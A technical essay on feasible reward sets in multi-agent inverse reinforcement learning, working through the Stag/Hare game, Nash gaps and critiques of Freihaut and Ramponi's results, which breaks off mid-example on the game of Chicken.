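# Feasible reward sets in multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning, and entropy regularization as a way to a unique equilibrium

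## Background: inferring rewards from one agent and from several

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores what an agent does, and looks for behaviour that scores well. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches an agent's behaviour, assumes that it scores well under the agent's own reward function, and tries to work out that function. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers to learn their preferences, and an engineer who records expert helicopter pilots to find a reward that will make a machine fly the same way. Multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning poses the same problem for several agents whose actions affect one another's results. According to Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent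 Systems*, people infer rewards either to interpret observed behaviour or to train new agents whose behaviour fits the same motives.

Suppose two hunters go out every morning and always hunt stag, which takes two people, rather than hare, which one person can catch alone. Each may prefer venison and trust the other to turn up, but would switch to hare if the other did. Or each may simply enjoy stalking stag and would do it alone, even though they would catch nothing. They may also care very little about the meat and just want to do whatever the other is doing. Or one of them could be there purely for the other's sake (Villin and Dimitrakakis treat altruism as a motive separate from an agent's own reward). A thousand mornings of records would not show which explanation is right, because both hunters did the same thing every time. But if one hunter got a new partner who only hunts hare, what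 that hunter did next would depend on which explanation is right.

### Games, policies and equilibria

A normal-form game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every joint action, which is a combination of one action per player. All players choose once, at the same time. A player's policy assigns a probability to each of that player's actions, and a joint policy consists of one policy per player. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Two players can therefore be in a Nash equilibrium that both dislike, if escaping it would require them to change their policies together.

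The hunters meet every day, and in many settings what players do today changes what they face tomorrow. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, models this. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) describes it as a combination of the Markov decision process, which has one player and many states, and the matrix game, which has many players and one state. In each period, the players choose a joint action a in the current state s, player i receives the reward Rᵢ(s, a), and the game moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s) now gives player i's action probabilities in every state, and the players randomize independently of one another. Later rewards count for less because a reward t periods away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9,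 a reward of 1 in every period, starting now and continuing forever, has a discounted total of 10.

Two functions keep track of how well a player does under a joint policy π. The value Vᵢ(s) is the total discounted reward that player i can expect from state s onwards. The Q-function is the same total when the players first take a particular joint action a and only then follow π:

Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ (PVᵢ)(s, a)

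Here (PVᵢ)(s, a) is the expected value of Vᵢ at the next state. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium of the Markov game if no player can raise its value by changing only its own policy. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) characterize the rewards that fit an observed Nash equilibrium. They require the equilibrium condition to hold from every state, including states that the players would rarely reach.

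Now hold everyone's policy fixed except one player's. From that player's point of view the others have become part of the environment, and what remains is an ordinary single-agent problem. With two players, where player 2 plays action b with probability ν(b | s), player 1 faces these rewards and transitions:

R^ν(s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) R(s, a, b)

P^ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b)

This is the induced decision problem, where R^ν is player 1's reward averaged over the opponent's action probabilities. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium exactly when each player's policy is optimal in the decision problem that the other players' policies induce. A lot of single-agent theory therefore carries over. *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2021) uses such a reduction to turn an N-agent inverse problem into N single-agent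 problems. But if player 2 never plays b in state s, the averaging gives R(s, a, b) weight zero, so that reward has no effect on player 1's problem.

### All the rewards that fit one agent

Even with one agent, the inverse problem has no unique answer, because a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this "degeneracy" in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The extreme case is the reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour, as *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) points out. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because the reward remains undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace this point back to Russell in 1998.

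Many algorithms respond by choosing one reward from the set by some extra criterion. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, study the whole set instead, which they call the feasible reward set. They show that a reward R makes the expert's policy π optimal if and only if somebody can write it as

R(s, a) = −A(s, a)·1{π(a | s) = 0} + V(s) − γ (PV)(s, a)

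for some function A that is never negative and some function V of the state. The indicator 1{π(a | s) = 0} equals 1 for actions the expert never takes in state s, and 0 for the rest.

Any reward of this form makes the expert's policy optimal. For an action the expert takes, the first term vanishes, so the reward now plus the discounted value later, as measured by V, equals V(s). V is therefore the value function of the expert's policy, and all the actions the expert uses are equally good. For an action the expert avoids, the same sum is V(s) − A(s, a), which is no greater, so no deviation improves on the policy. Conversely, any reward that makes the policy optimal has this form. To show this, let V be the policy's value function under that reward, and let A(s, a) be the amount by which Q(s, a) falls short of V(s). Rearranging gives the formula.

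So A is a shortfall, the amount the agent would lose by trying the action once and then returning to its usual policy. (Reinforcement learning more often uses the letter A for the "advantage" of an action, which for an avoided action is minus this quantity.) The observer knows only that the shortfall is not negative. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) use the same formula for tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, and point out that it depends on whether the expert ever plays an action, not on how often. An agent that maximizes reward mixes only between actions it values equally, so the observer learns the same thing from an action played 1% of the time as from one played 99% of the time. If the observer instead assumes that agents get a bonus for randomizing, as in entropy-regularized games, the exact probabilities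 matter because they reflect how much better one action is than another.

The other part, V − γPV, looks odd at first. Why should an observer be free to pick any V whatsoever? The answer is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Take any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Over a whole run, the additions are

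[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent's total shifts by an amount that depends only on where it started, so its ranking of policies stays the same. Setting Φ = −V and averaging over the next state gives exactly V − γPV.

Two such rewards can look very different even in a small case. An agent starts at a camp, where it can stay or walk to a valley, and once in the valley it remains there. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose the agent always walks at once and the shortfall for staying at the camp is 0.5. If V is zero everywhere, the formula gives a reward of −0.5 for each period spent waiting at the camp and zero for everything else. If V is zero at the camp and 10 in the valley, the formula gives −9 for walking, 1 for each period in the valley, and still −0.5 for waiting. The agent walks at once under both rewards, but under the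 first it is leaving a slightly unpleasant camp, while under the second it is accepting a large immediate loss for a lasting benefit.

The two agents behave differently if the environment changes. If the path floods and each attempt to walk succeeds only half the time, the first agent keeps trying, since it incurs no penalty for an attempt. For the second, trying until it succeeds has a value v that solves v = −9 + 0.9(½·10 + ½v), or about −8.2, while waiting at the camp forever is worth −5, so it stays there. Potential shaping would not have caused this difference, because it depends on the move that actually happens and would add no penalty for a failed attempt. The feasible-set formula instead averages over next states with the old probabilities and fixes the result as a reward for the action. To get guarantees for a reward learned in one environment and used in another, Metelli and colleagues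 have to assume that every reward feasible in the first is also feasible in the second. This is a strong assumption, but they see no way to avoid it in their setting, because seeing an expert choose an action shows that the action is optimal but not how bad the alternatives are.

### Why the ambiguity is milder with one agent

The single-agent ambiguity is fairly mild as long as the environment stays the same. Under any given reward, all optimal policies have the same value from every state, so by that measure it doesn't matter which one a learning algorithm finds. If the expert is deterministic and every shortfall is strictly positive, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. An observer can then pick any such reward, even one far from the true reward, solve for the best policy, and recover the expert's behaviour.

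Freihaut and Ramponi base the contrast with games on the first of these facts, that all single-agent optima share one value. That fact alone makes the single-agent case look slightly better than it is. Under the zero reward, all policies also share one value, and many of them may be terrible under the true reward. Excluding these requires the strict shortfall.

Part of this reassurance carries over to games with several players. Lu and colleagues prove that potential shaping, with a separate potential for each player, preserves every Nash equilibrium and shifts each player's value in a state by that player's potential there. This works because the cancellation above holds for each player separately, whatever the others do. The freedom to choose V therefore causes no new problems in games.

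All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, give a player the same expected payoff. In a general-sum game, where the payoffs need not cancel, expected payoffs can differ between equilibria, sometimes by a lot and for every player at once. Strict shortfalls are also no longer enough to identify the experts' equilibrium. They ensure that each player would lose by being the only one to deviate from it, but they don't remove other equilibria from the game. An algorithm that computes an equilibrium from the inferred rewards may therefore find a different one from the one the experts played, with different expected payoffs.

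### The Stag/Hare game

The game between the two hunters is the smallest example, and Freihaut and Ramponi use a game of the same form. Each player chooses Stag or Hare. The payoffs below are one possible set, with player 1's listed first.

| | Player 2: Stag | Player 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Two differences determine how a player should act. Let d1 be the gain from choosing Stag over Hare when the opponent plays Stag, and d2 the same gain when the opponent plays Hare. Here d1 = 4 − 3 = 1 and d2 = 0 − 2 = −2. The game is symmetric, so both players have the same pair; in general each has its own. If the opponent plays Stag with probability q, the induced decision problem comes down to the sign of

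q·d1 + (1 − q)·d2

with Stag the better choice when this is positive and Hare when it is negative.

When d1 is positive and d2 is negative, as in the table, each player wants to match the other, and the game is a coordination game. It has three equilibria: both players hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each plays Stag with probability 2/3, the value of q at which the expression above is zero. Their payoffs to each player are 4, 2 and 8/3, respectively. If the payoff for hunting stag alone rises from 0 to 3, for a hunter who enjoys the stalk whether or not it succeeds, then d2 = 3 − 2 = 1. Stag is now dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the opponent does, and the only equilibrium is for both to hunt stag.

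The two differences determine which joint policies are equilibria, but not how much each equilibrium is worth to the players. For example, adding 5 to both of player 1's payoffs in the Hare column, and doing the same for player 2, changes neither d1 nor d2. But each player now gets 7 when both hunt hare, more than the 4 each gets when both hunt stag.

If an observer only ever sees both players hunt stag, then q = 1 and the expression reduces to d1. Assuming the hunters are playing a Nash equilibrium, the thousand mornings of records show that d1 is not negative, but they don't constrain d2.

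## All rewards that make one observed Nash equilibrium stable

The hunters' records leave d2 free because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from deviating alone. The same condition defines the feasible reward set of any Markov game: for one observed joint policy, Freihaut and Ramponi collect all reward profiles that make it a Nash equilibrium. Ties are allowed, so the zero reward belongs to the set. (In a version from February 2025, Freihaut and Ramponi required a strict loss from every alternative policy. No reward can satisfy that, because the alternatives include the policy the player already follows.)

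### From "no gain" to linear inequalities

Let player 1 follow the policy μ and player 2 the policy ν, and let R and V be player 1's reward and value functions. With more than two players, b stands for the joint action of all the others. A new policy could differ from μ in many states at once, but an observer only needs to check one change at a time. In player 1's induced decision problem, as in any single-agent problem, a policy is optimal if no one-off change of action improves on it. So player 1 has no reason to deviate if and only if, for every state s and every action a,

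Σ_b ν(b | s) [R(s, a, b) + γ (PV)(s, a, b)] ≤ V(s)

The left side is what player 1 can expect from playing a once and then going back to μ.

V depends on R, so this isn't yet a condition on R alone. To get one, write R and Q as long vectors with one entry for each state and joint action, and write the joint policy π as a matrix that averages such a vector over the joint actions played in each state. Then V = πQ, and the definition Q = R + γPV becomes

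Q = R + γPπQ, and therefore Q = (I − γPπ)⁻¹R

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. Now let π̃ be the joint policy in which player 1 always plays a and everybody else does what they did before. The no-gain condition says that π̃Q ≤ πQ, or

(π − π̃)(I − γPπ)⁻¹R ≥ 0

with one such block of inequalities for each action a. Although π̃ plays a everywhere, it multiplies the Q-function of π, so each row still tests a single deviation in a single state.

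Freihaut and Ramponi prove this for any number of players. They extend a two-player result from *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018), which applies the matrix I + γP(I − γπP)⁻¹π to R. Multiplying this matrix by I − γPπ gives the identity, so the two forms agree. The older form takes less computation because it only inverts a matrix with one row per state.

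In a game with several states, the inequalities limit the sum of present and discounted future rewards, so a deviation can bring a high immediate reward and still not be worthwhile. Suppose the first hare that either hunter takes ends the partnership for good, and player 1 gets a reward of c every day afterwards. With γ = 0.9, hunting stag together forever is worth 10·R(Stag, Stag), and taking a hare today is worth R(Hare, Stag) + 9c. If R(Stag, Stag) is 4 and c is 2, R(Hare, Stag) could be as high as 22 and player 1 would gain nothing by taking the hare. An observer who ignored the future would wrongly conclude that R(Hare, Stag) was at most 4.

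### A cone for each player

The matrix in front of R depends only on the observed policy and the transition probabilities, so the condition is linear in R. If two rewards satisfy it, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. Each player's feasible set is therefore a convex cone with the zero reward at its tip, and the observer can't learn a reward's scale from equilibrium play. Many papers bound the rewards, which cuts the cone off but doesn't change its directions.

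Player 1's inequalities contain only player 1's reward, so the set of feasible profiles is the product of the players' cones. Any reward that explains one hunter's behavior can be paired with any reward that explains the other's. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani et al., 2026) describes the set the same way for two-player normal-form games. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues prefer to keep the whole set and let the user narrow it later, for example with the knowledge that the game is symmetric. In the Stag/Hare game, symmetry reduces the number of unknown payoffs from eight to four, but d2 stays free.

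Knowing that the game is zero-sum helps more. Player 2's reward is then −R, so a single table has to satisfy both players' inequalities. If the players always choose a* and b* in a one-shot game, then

R(a, b*) ≤ R(a*, b*) ≤ R(a*, b)

for all a and b. This constrains a whole row of the table as well as a whole column. In a two-by-two game, only one entry remains that no inequality mentions.

### Pure and mixed observations

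In a pure equilibrium, every player chooses one action with certainty in each state. The inequality for the chosen action is trivial, which leaves |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities for a player with |A| actions in a game with |S| states. These inequalities involve only the rewards at joint actions where the opponents play their observed actions. With 10 states and two players who have 5 actions each, a player's reward table has 250 entries. The observation puts 40 inequalities on 50 of them and leaves the other 200 unconstrained. With four such players, the table has 6,250 entries, and the 40 inequalities still involve only 50.

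When a player mixes, the inequality becomes an equality for every action the player uses, because a player in equilibrium never uses an inferior action. If all players use all their actions in every state, all |S|(|A| − 1) conditions are equations. Unlike an inequality, each equation lowers the dimension of the feasible set by one. In the two-player example, the set shrinks from a 250-dimensional cone to a 210-dimensional subspace.

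A thinner set isn't always more informative about what the observer wants to know. Suppose both hunters independently play Stag with probability 2/3. Player 1 must then be indifferent between Stag and Hare, so ⅔·d1 + ⅓·d2 = 0, or d2 = −2·d1. The observer now knows how d1 and d2 are related, which the pure observation could not show, but no longer knows the sign of d1. If d1 = 1 and d2 = −2, the hunters want to match each other, and if d1 = −1 and d2 = 2, each wants to do the opposite of the other.

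The probabilities in that equation are player 2's. Player 1's own frequencies don't appear, just as in the single-agent case. How often a hunter goes after stag is therefore evidence about the other hunter's payoffs. An indifferent player has no reason of its own to prefer one mixture to another, but its mixture has to keep the opponent indifferent too.

The set of feasible rewards therefore depends heavily on whether an action has probability zero or merely a tiny probability, and Barbara and colleagues build their analysis around this distinction. In their example, one player has a fixed action and the other chooses between two. In the hunters' case, if both always hunt stag, the observer can infer only that d1 ≥ 0. If one hunter sometimes takes a hare, however rarely, while the partner still always hunts stag, the condition becomes d1 = 0. Taking a hare on one morning in a thousand, perhaps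 because of a sore ankle, would then imply that the hunter doesn't care which animal to hunt. No finite record can reliably distinguish a probability of zero from a sufficiently small one, and Barbara and colleagues prove that without further assumptions there are cases where no amount of data is enough to estimate the set.

One way out is to let players fall short of their best response by some small amount α. For a hunter who takes a hare with probability p, the condition is then

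−α/(1 − p) ≤ d1 ≤ α/p

With α = 0.01 and p = 0.001, d1 can lie between about −0.01 and 10. On the scale of the payoffs in the Stag/Hare table, this is practically the old condition that d1 is not negative, so the single hare no longer matters.

### Correcting the explicit formula

The inequalities can test a given reward, but they don't show how to write down all the feasible ones. For a single agent, the formula of Metelli and colleagues does this with a value function V and a shortfall A. Freihaut and Ramponi offer a counterpart for pure equilibria. In two-player notation, where the players choose a* and b* in state s, it says that a reward is feasible for player 1 if and only if

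R(s, a, b) = V(s) − γ(PV)(s, a, b) − A(s, a, b)·1{a ≠ a* and b = b*}

for some V and some A that is never negative.

We can try this on the Stag/Hare game, where the hunters were seen playing (Stag, Stag). The game is played once, so the γ term drops out. The indicator equals 1 only when player 1 hunts hare and player 2 hunts stag. At the other three joint actions, the formula sets the payoff to V, so d2 must be exactly zero. The table gives player 1's payoffs in the original game and in two games that Freihaut and Ramponi list as feasible after the same observation. Player 1's action is listed first.

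| | Stag, Stag | Stag, Hare | Hare, Stag | Hare, Hare | d1 | d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stag/Hare game | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Freihaut and Ramponi, first example | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Freihaut and Ramponi, second example | 2 | −1 | 2 | −10 | 0 | 9 |
| Any reward of the printed form | V | V | V − A | V | A | 0 |

All three games satisfy d1 ≥ 0, so they are feasible, but the printed formula produces none of them, not even the game the hunters are actually playing. Every reward the formula does produce is feasible, but it leaves out most of the feasible set.

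The error is in the second half of the proof. Given a feasible reward, Freihaut and Ramponi set A = V − Q at every joint action. Substituting this into the formula gives the right Q where the indicator is 1, and Q = V where it is 0. Q = V is correct at the observed joint action, but Q need not equal V when the opponent deviates from the equilibrium. The original argument of Metelli and colleagues works because a single agent has no opponent who could deviate. The February 2025 version has the same formula but doesn't require A ≥ 0, so it also admits infeasible rewards, since a negative A makes Hare the better reply to Stag.

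The repair is to add a term W:

R(s, a, b) = V(s) − γ(PV)(s, a, b) − A(s, a)·1{μ(a | s) = 0} + W(s, a, b)

Here V is any function of the state, A is never negative, and W can be anything whose average over the opponent's observed play is zero:

Σ_b ν(b | s) W(s, a, b) = 0 for every s and a

This version also covers mixed equilibria. Averaging both sides over ν removes W and leaves the single-agent formula for player 1's induced decision problem, so μ is optimal there. Conversely, for any feasible R, we can choose V and A as in the single-agent proof and define W as the remainder. W averages to zero because V and A already account for all of player 1's averaged reward.

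In a pure equilibrium, the averaging condition requires W to be zero when the opponent plays b* and leaves it unrestricted otherwise, so the reward is arbitrary at every joint action where the opponent deviates. For example, the original Stag/Hare game has V = 4, a shortfall of 1 for Hare, and W equal to −4 at (Stag, Hare) and −1 at (Hare, Hare).

The omission probably has little effect on the error bounds that Freihaut and Ramponi derive from the formula for pure equilibria. Those bounds require each reward in the true set to have a close match in the estimated set. Once the observer knows which actions the players use, the matching reward can use the same W, which then adds no error. Freihaut and Ramponi's inequalities don't rely on the formula, so they remain correct.

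V and A are free for a single agent too, but W exists only in games. It contains |S||A|(|B| − 1) free numbers, where |B| is the number of joint actions the opponents have. This count is the same for pure and mixed observations, and the mixture only changes which combinations of rewards are free. A fully mixed equilibrium removes A, since every action is used, but not W. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) similarly points out that observing an agent against one fixed policy reveals its preferences only under that interaction.

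### Earlier constraint sets

Linear constraints of this kind are older than the name "feasible reward set". Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, studied how to recover rewards and predict behaviour in games. According to Barbara and colleagues, they worked with correlated equilibria and obtained a polytope of compatible payoffs, a region bounded by linear inequalities. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying its own recommendation. If p(a, b) is the probability of each joint action, the condition for player 1 is

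Σ_b p(a, b) [R(a, b) − R(a′, b)] ≥ 0

for every recommended action a and every alternative a′. When the players randomize independently, this reduces to the Nash condition.

Correlation can give the observer more information. Suppose the hunters use the weather as a signal, both hunting stag on clear mornings and hare on wet ones, each half the time. On a clear morning, each hunter knows that the partner is hunting stag and does the same, so d1 ≥ 0. Likewise, on a wet morning each knows that the partner is hunting hare and does the same, so d2 ≤ 0. These observations rule out that either hunter strictly prefers stag whatever the other does. Observing only (Stag, Stag), however often, would not rule this out. An observer who missed the signal and assumed independent mixing would conclude that d1 + d2 = 0, which is false for the original game.

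Lin, Adams and Beling extended the correlated condition to Markov games. They also considered stronger assumptions about the kind of equilibrium the players have reached. In a coordination equilibrium, for instance, each player gets its highest payoff in the game. If (Stag, Stag) is such an equilibrium, R(Stag, Stag) must be at least as large as each of the other three payoffs. This puts an upper limit on both payoffs that make up d2, but d2 can still have either sign.

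Finding some reward that satisfies the constraints is easy when the reward table is small enough to write out, since each player's inequalities form a linear program. But with n players and k actions each, the table has kⁿ entries per state. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2015) studied succinct games, where a small number of parameters generates the whole table. Freihaut and Ramponi report that Kuleshov and Schrijvers found polynomial-time algorithms for a relaxed form of correlated equilibrium when the structure of the game is known, and showed that the problem is NP-hard when it isn't. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude from this that we shouldn't expect a polynomial-time method for inverting Nash equilibria without further assumptions. That seems too broad, because their own inequalities give a polynomial-time method when the table is explicit and the policy is known.

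Choosing a useful reward from the set is harder. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) derives necessary and sufficient linear constraints for zero-sum Markov games, then uses a Gaussian prior to select one reward. It tests the method on a simulated soccer game with 800 states, using both players' complete policies, so there is no sampling error. A new player then uses the inferred reward to plan against one of the original players in a version of the game where the ball changes hands less easily.

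With the true reward, the new player won 49.95% of the decided games. It won none with a reward inferred from a vague prior, which gave a player 0.8 points for having the ball and treated all entries of the reward table as unrelated. A player choosing actions at random won 22.78%. The new player won 49.58% when the prior kept the same crude guess about points but also encoded which entries should vary together, for example because the value of a shot depends only on where the shooter stands. Both inferred rewards came from the same observed policies and equilibrium constraints, so the difference between their win rates came from the prior alone.

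## How multiple equilibria make the feasible set misleading

In the soccer test, the new player planned against one opponent whose policy stayed fixed. Often, though, an observer wants to give the inferred rewards to a whole new team, compute an equilibrium and have the team play it. Barbara and colleagues contrast this with much of economics, where the goal is to learn the payoffs themselves, for instance to redesign an auction.

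Multiple equilibria can cause two problems, even without sampling error. First, the inferred rewards may have equilibria that the true game lacks, and the new team may settle on one of them. Second, the observer may not know which of the true game's equilibria the original players were in, and so can't tell which inequalities the rewards must satisfy. An observer who knows the players' full joint policy has only the first problem.

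### The Nash gap

To measure the damage, Freihaut and Ramponi use the Nash gap, which is the most that any one player could gain by deviating alone from the new team's joint policy π̂, under the true rewards R:

E(π̂, R) = maxᵢ max_πᵢ [Vᵢ(πᵢ, π̂₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π̂)]

Here π̂₋ᵢ denotes the policies of all players except i. The gap is zero if π̂ is an equilibrium of the true game and positive otherwise. When rewards lie between −1 and 1, a player can gain at most 2 per period, so no gap exceeds 2/(1−γ). A gap that grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ) is therefore as large as possible, up to a constant factor.

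In the original Stag/Hare game, two hunters who always hunt hare have a Nash gap of zero, although each gets 2 a morning and would get 4 if both switched to stag. Because the Nash gap doesn't measure how well the players do, *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) also defines a value gap, the largest amount by which any player falls short of its value under the experts' policy. If the experts hunt stag, the hare hunters' value gap is 2/(1−γ), or 20 when γ = 0.9.

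### A feasible reward with two new equilibria

Freihaut and Ramponi's main negative result, Proposition 3.4, covers any inverse algorithm that picks a non-constant reward from the feasible set, paired with any learning method that then finds an equilibrium for that reward. They claim that for every such pair there is a Markov game in which the resulting policy has a Nash gap of order 1/(1−γ), even if the observer knew the experts' equilibrium exactly.

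The proof uses a game that starts in state s0, where each player chooses a1 or a2. The joint action determines whether the game moves to s1, s2 or s3, where it stays forever. The table gives the true rewards and one possible inferred reward, with player 1's listed first where the players differ.

| Joint action in s0 | Next state | True reward in s0 | True reward per period afterwards | Inferred reward in s0 | Inferred reward per period afterwards |
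|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a1 | s1 | 3, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| a1, a2 | s2 | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, 2 | 1 |
| a2, a1 | s2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| a2, a2 | s3 | 2, 3 | 1 | −2, −2 | −1 |

In the true game, both players want to match but disagree about which action to match on, so (a1, a1) and (a2, a2) are both equilibria. Suppose the experts play (a1, a1). This is still an equilibrium under the inferred reward, but a player who switches alone gets the same payoff, 2 now and 1 per period afterwards. That tie makes both mismatches equilibria too. At (a1, a2), for example, player 2 gains nothing by switching back to a1, and player 1 would lose by joining player 2 on a2.

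Under the true rewards, both players get 0 in every period if their actions mismatch. At (a1, a2), either player could switch and get 2 now and 1 in every later period, so the Nash gap is 2 + γ/(1−γ). At (a2, a1), it is 3 + γ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, these gaps are 11 and 12. If the learning method picks one of the three pure equilibria of the inferred game at random, Freihaut and Ramponi give an expected gap of 2/(3(1−γ)), or about 6.7. This is a lower bound, because they count a gap of only 1/(1−γ) for each mismatch. The exact expected gap is 1 + 2/(3(1−γ)), or about 7.7.

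The inferred game has also lost an equilibrium. Both players would now leave (a2, a2), which was perfectly stable in the true game.

Freihaut and Ramponi also ran a simulation on this game with 10,000 repetitions. In each one, they used an inverse algorithm to choose a reward that fitted the demonstrated equilibrium. They then computed the equilibria of the inferred game, compared them with the true ones, picked one at random and measured its Nash gap under the true rewards. They report that new, exploitable equilibria appeared, and they plot the average number and average gap but don't give the values. They also don't name the inverse algorithm, and the results could depend heavily on it.

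### The same failure without ties

To see why, suppose that both players strictly prefer (a1, a1) to switching alone. Neither mismatch can then be an equilibrium, because each is one switch away from (a1, a1) and the player who switched would want to switch back. So after a pure demonstration in this game, a new pure equilibrium needs an exact tie. An algorithm that drew rewards at random from the feasible cone would almost never produce one. A linear-programming solver might do so often, since it tends to return corners of the feasible region, where some inequalities hold with equality. (A mixed demonstration could also let in new equilibria, because it leaves open whether the players want to match or mismatch.)

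The ties also conflict with Freihaut and Ramponi's own definitions. Their criterion for a successful algorithm defines the equilibria of the inferred game with strict inequalities, which none of the three equilibria above would satisfy.

The problem does not depend on ties. Suppose the hunters who enjoy the stalk, for whom d1 = d2 = 1, play every morning in a game with a single state. They always hunt stag. An observer infers every reward correctly except the one for hunting stag alone, which it infers to be 1 instead of 3.

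| Payoff to each hunter | Both hunt stag | Stag alone | Hare while the other hunts stag | Both hunt hare | d1 | d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True game | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Inferred game | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

The inferred reward is feasible by a margin, because d1 is strictly positive. But it turns a game with a dominant action into a coordination game, where (Hare, Hare) is a strict equilibrium. If the new team settles on that equilibrium, each hunter could gain 1 every morning under the true rewards by switching to stag, so the Nash gap is 1/(1−γ), or 10 with γ = 0.9.

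This failure can happen with any inferred rewards for which d1 is positive and d2 is negative for both players. If the algorithm is equally likely to choose either sign for each player's d2, independently, it chooses such rewards a quarter of the time. The failure occurs only if the learning method also settles on the wrong equilibrium. The inferred game still has the equilibrium (Stag, Stag), with a gap of zero, and a mixed equilibrium in which each hunter plays Stag half the time, with a gap of 5.

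An observer who simply copied these hunters would do much better. Bergerault and colleagues prove that if each of n experts plays a dominant policy, copying them gives a Nash gap of at most 2nε/(1−γ)², where ε measures how far the copied action probabilities are from the experts' in the states the experts visit. In the hunters' game, we can calculate the gap directly. It is 0.1 if the copies mistakenly take a hare on 1% of mornings, a hundredth of the gap after the bad inference.

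### Not every algorithm fails

The tie-free game shows that a feasible reward can lead to a gap of order 1/(1−γ). Proposition 3.4 is too strong because it extends this to every algorithm that avoids constant rewards. A counterexample is an algorithm that gives each player a reward of 1 for taking their observed action in the current state and 0 for any other action, whatever the other players do. A player who sticks to the observed actions gets 1 in every period, the highest possible total, and loses 1 with each departure. The observed actions are strictly dominant, so the inferred game has only one equilibrium, the one the experts played. The Nash gap is therefore zero in the four-state game, in the hunters' game, and in any other Markov game where the experts' equilibrium is pure and the observer knows it in every state.

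Freihaut and Ramponi suggest that future work look for an algorithm that makes the observed equilibrium the only one. This is already an example of such an algorithm for pure equilibria.

Making a mixed equilibrium the only equilibrium is harder, because a player who mixes has to be indifferent between actions, but it is sometimes possible. If both hunters play Stag with probability 2/3, the observer can give hunter 1 the values d1 = 1 and d2 = −2, and hunter 2 the values d1 = −1 and d2 = 2. Hunter 1 then wants to match and hunter 2 wants to mismatch, so there is no pure equilibrium, and the observed mixture is the only equilibrium.

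Fu and colleagues had already proved a guarantee for normal-form games in 2021. Suppose the N experts are in a Nash equilibrium, and solving each player's single-agent problem gives a policy whose payoff is within ε of the expert's under every reward in a sufficiently rich class. Then the joint policy built from these solutions has a Nash gap of at most 2Nε in the true game. The proof assumes that players can't influence one another's state transitions, which is always true in a normal-form game but rarely true in a Markov game.

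Knowing the experts' policy in every state is also a strong requirement. Bergerault and colleagues adapt an example from Tang and colleagues (2024) in which the learned policy matches the experts exactly in every state they visit, yet still has a Nash gap of order 1/(1−γ). One player can steer the game into a state that the experts never visit. The other expert's policy there would have made this deviation unprofitable, but the demonstrations don't show it, so the learned policy may do something that the first player can exploit.

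### What such a reward loses

A reward for repeating the observed actions contains no more information than the policy itself. Suppose the hunters' true payoffs are those of the original Stag/Hare game, and one of them gets a new partner who only hunts hare. That hunter should switch to hare and get 2 a morning. Under the copying reward, Stag is still the best action, so the hunter would hunt stag alone and get nothing, forgoing a discounted total of 20 with γ = 0.9.

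Freihaut and Ramponi tested a similar change on a three-by-three grid where two agents each have to reach a goal. With few samples, a copied policy could do better in the original grid than a policy computed from inferred rewards. The copied policy still did reasonably well when upward moves in some cells succeeded only half the time. But after they put an obstacle in the middle, the first agent's copied policy never reached its goal, while the inferred rewards could be used to plan a new route.

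Inferring a reward instead of a policy doesn't guarantee this advantage, as Fu and colleagues found with the game of Chicken. Two drivers approach a crossing, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, they get 0. If both go straight, they crash and get −10. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. (Fu and colleagues' table appears to have these last two payoffs swapped, since the demonstrated behavior wouldn't be an equilibrium under the printed values.) In the demonstrations, driver 1 always swerves and driver 2 always goes straight.

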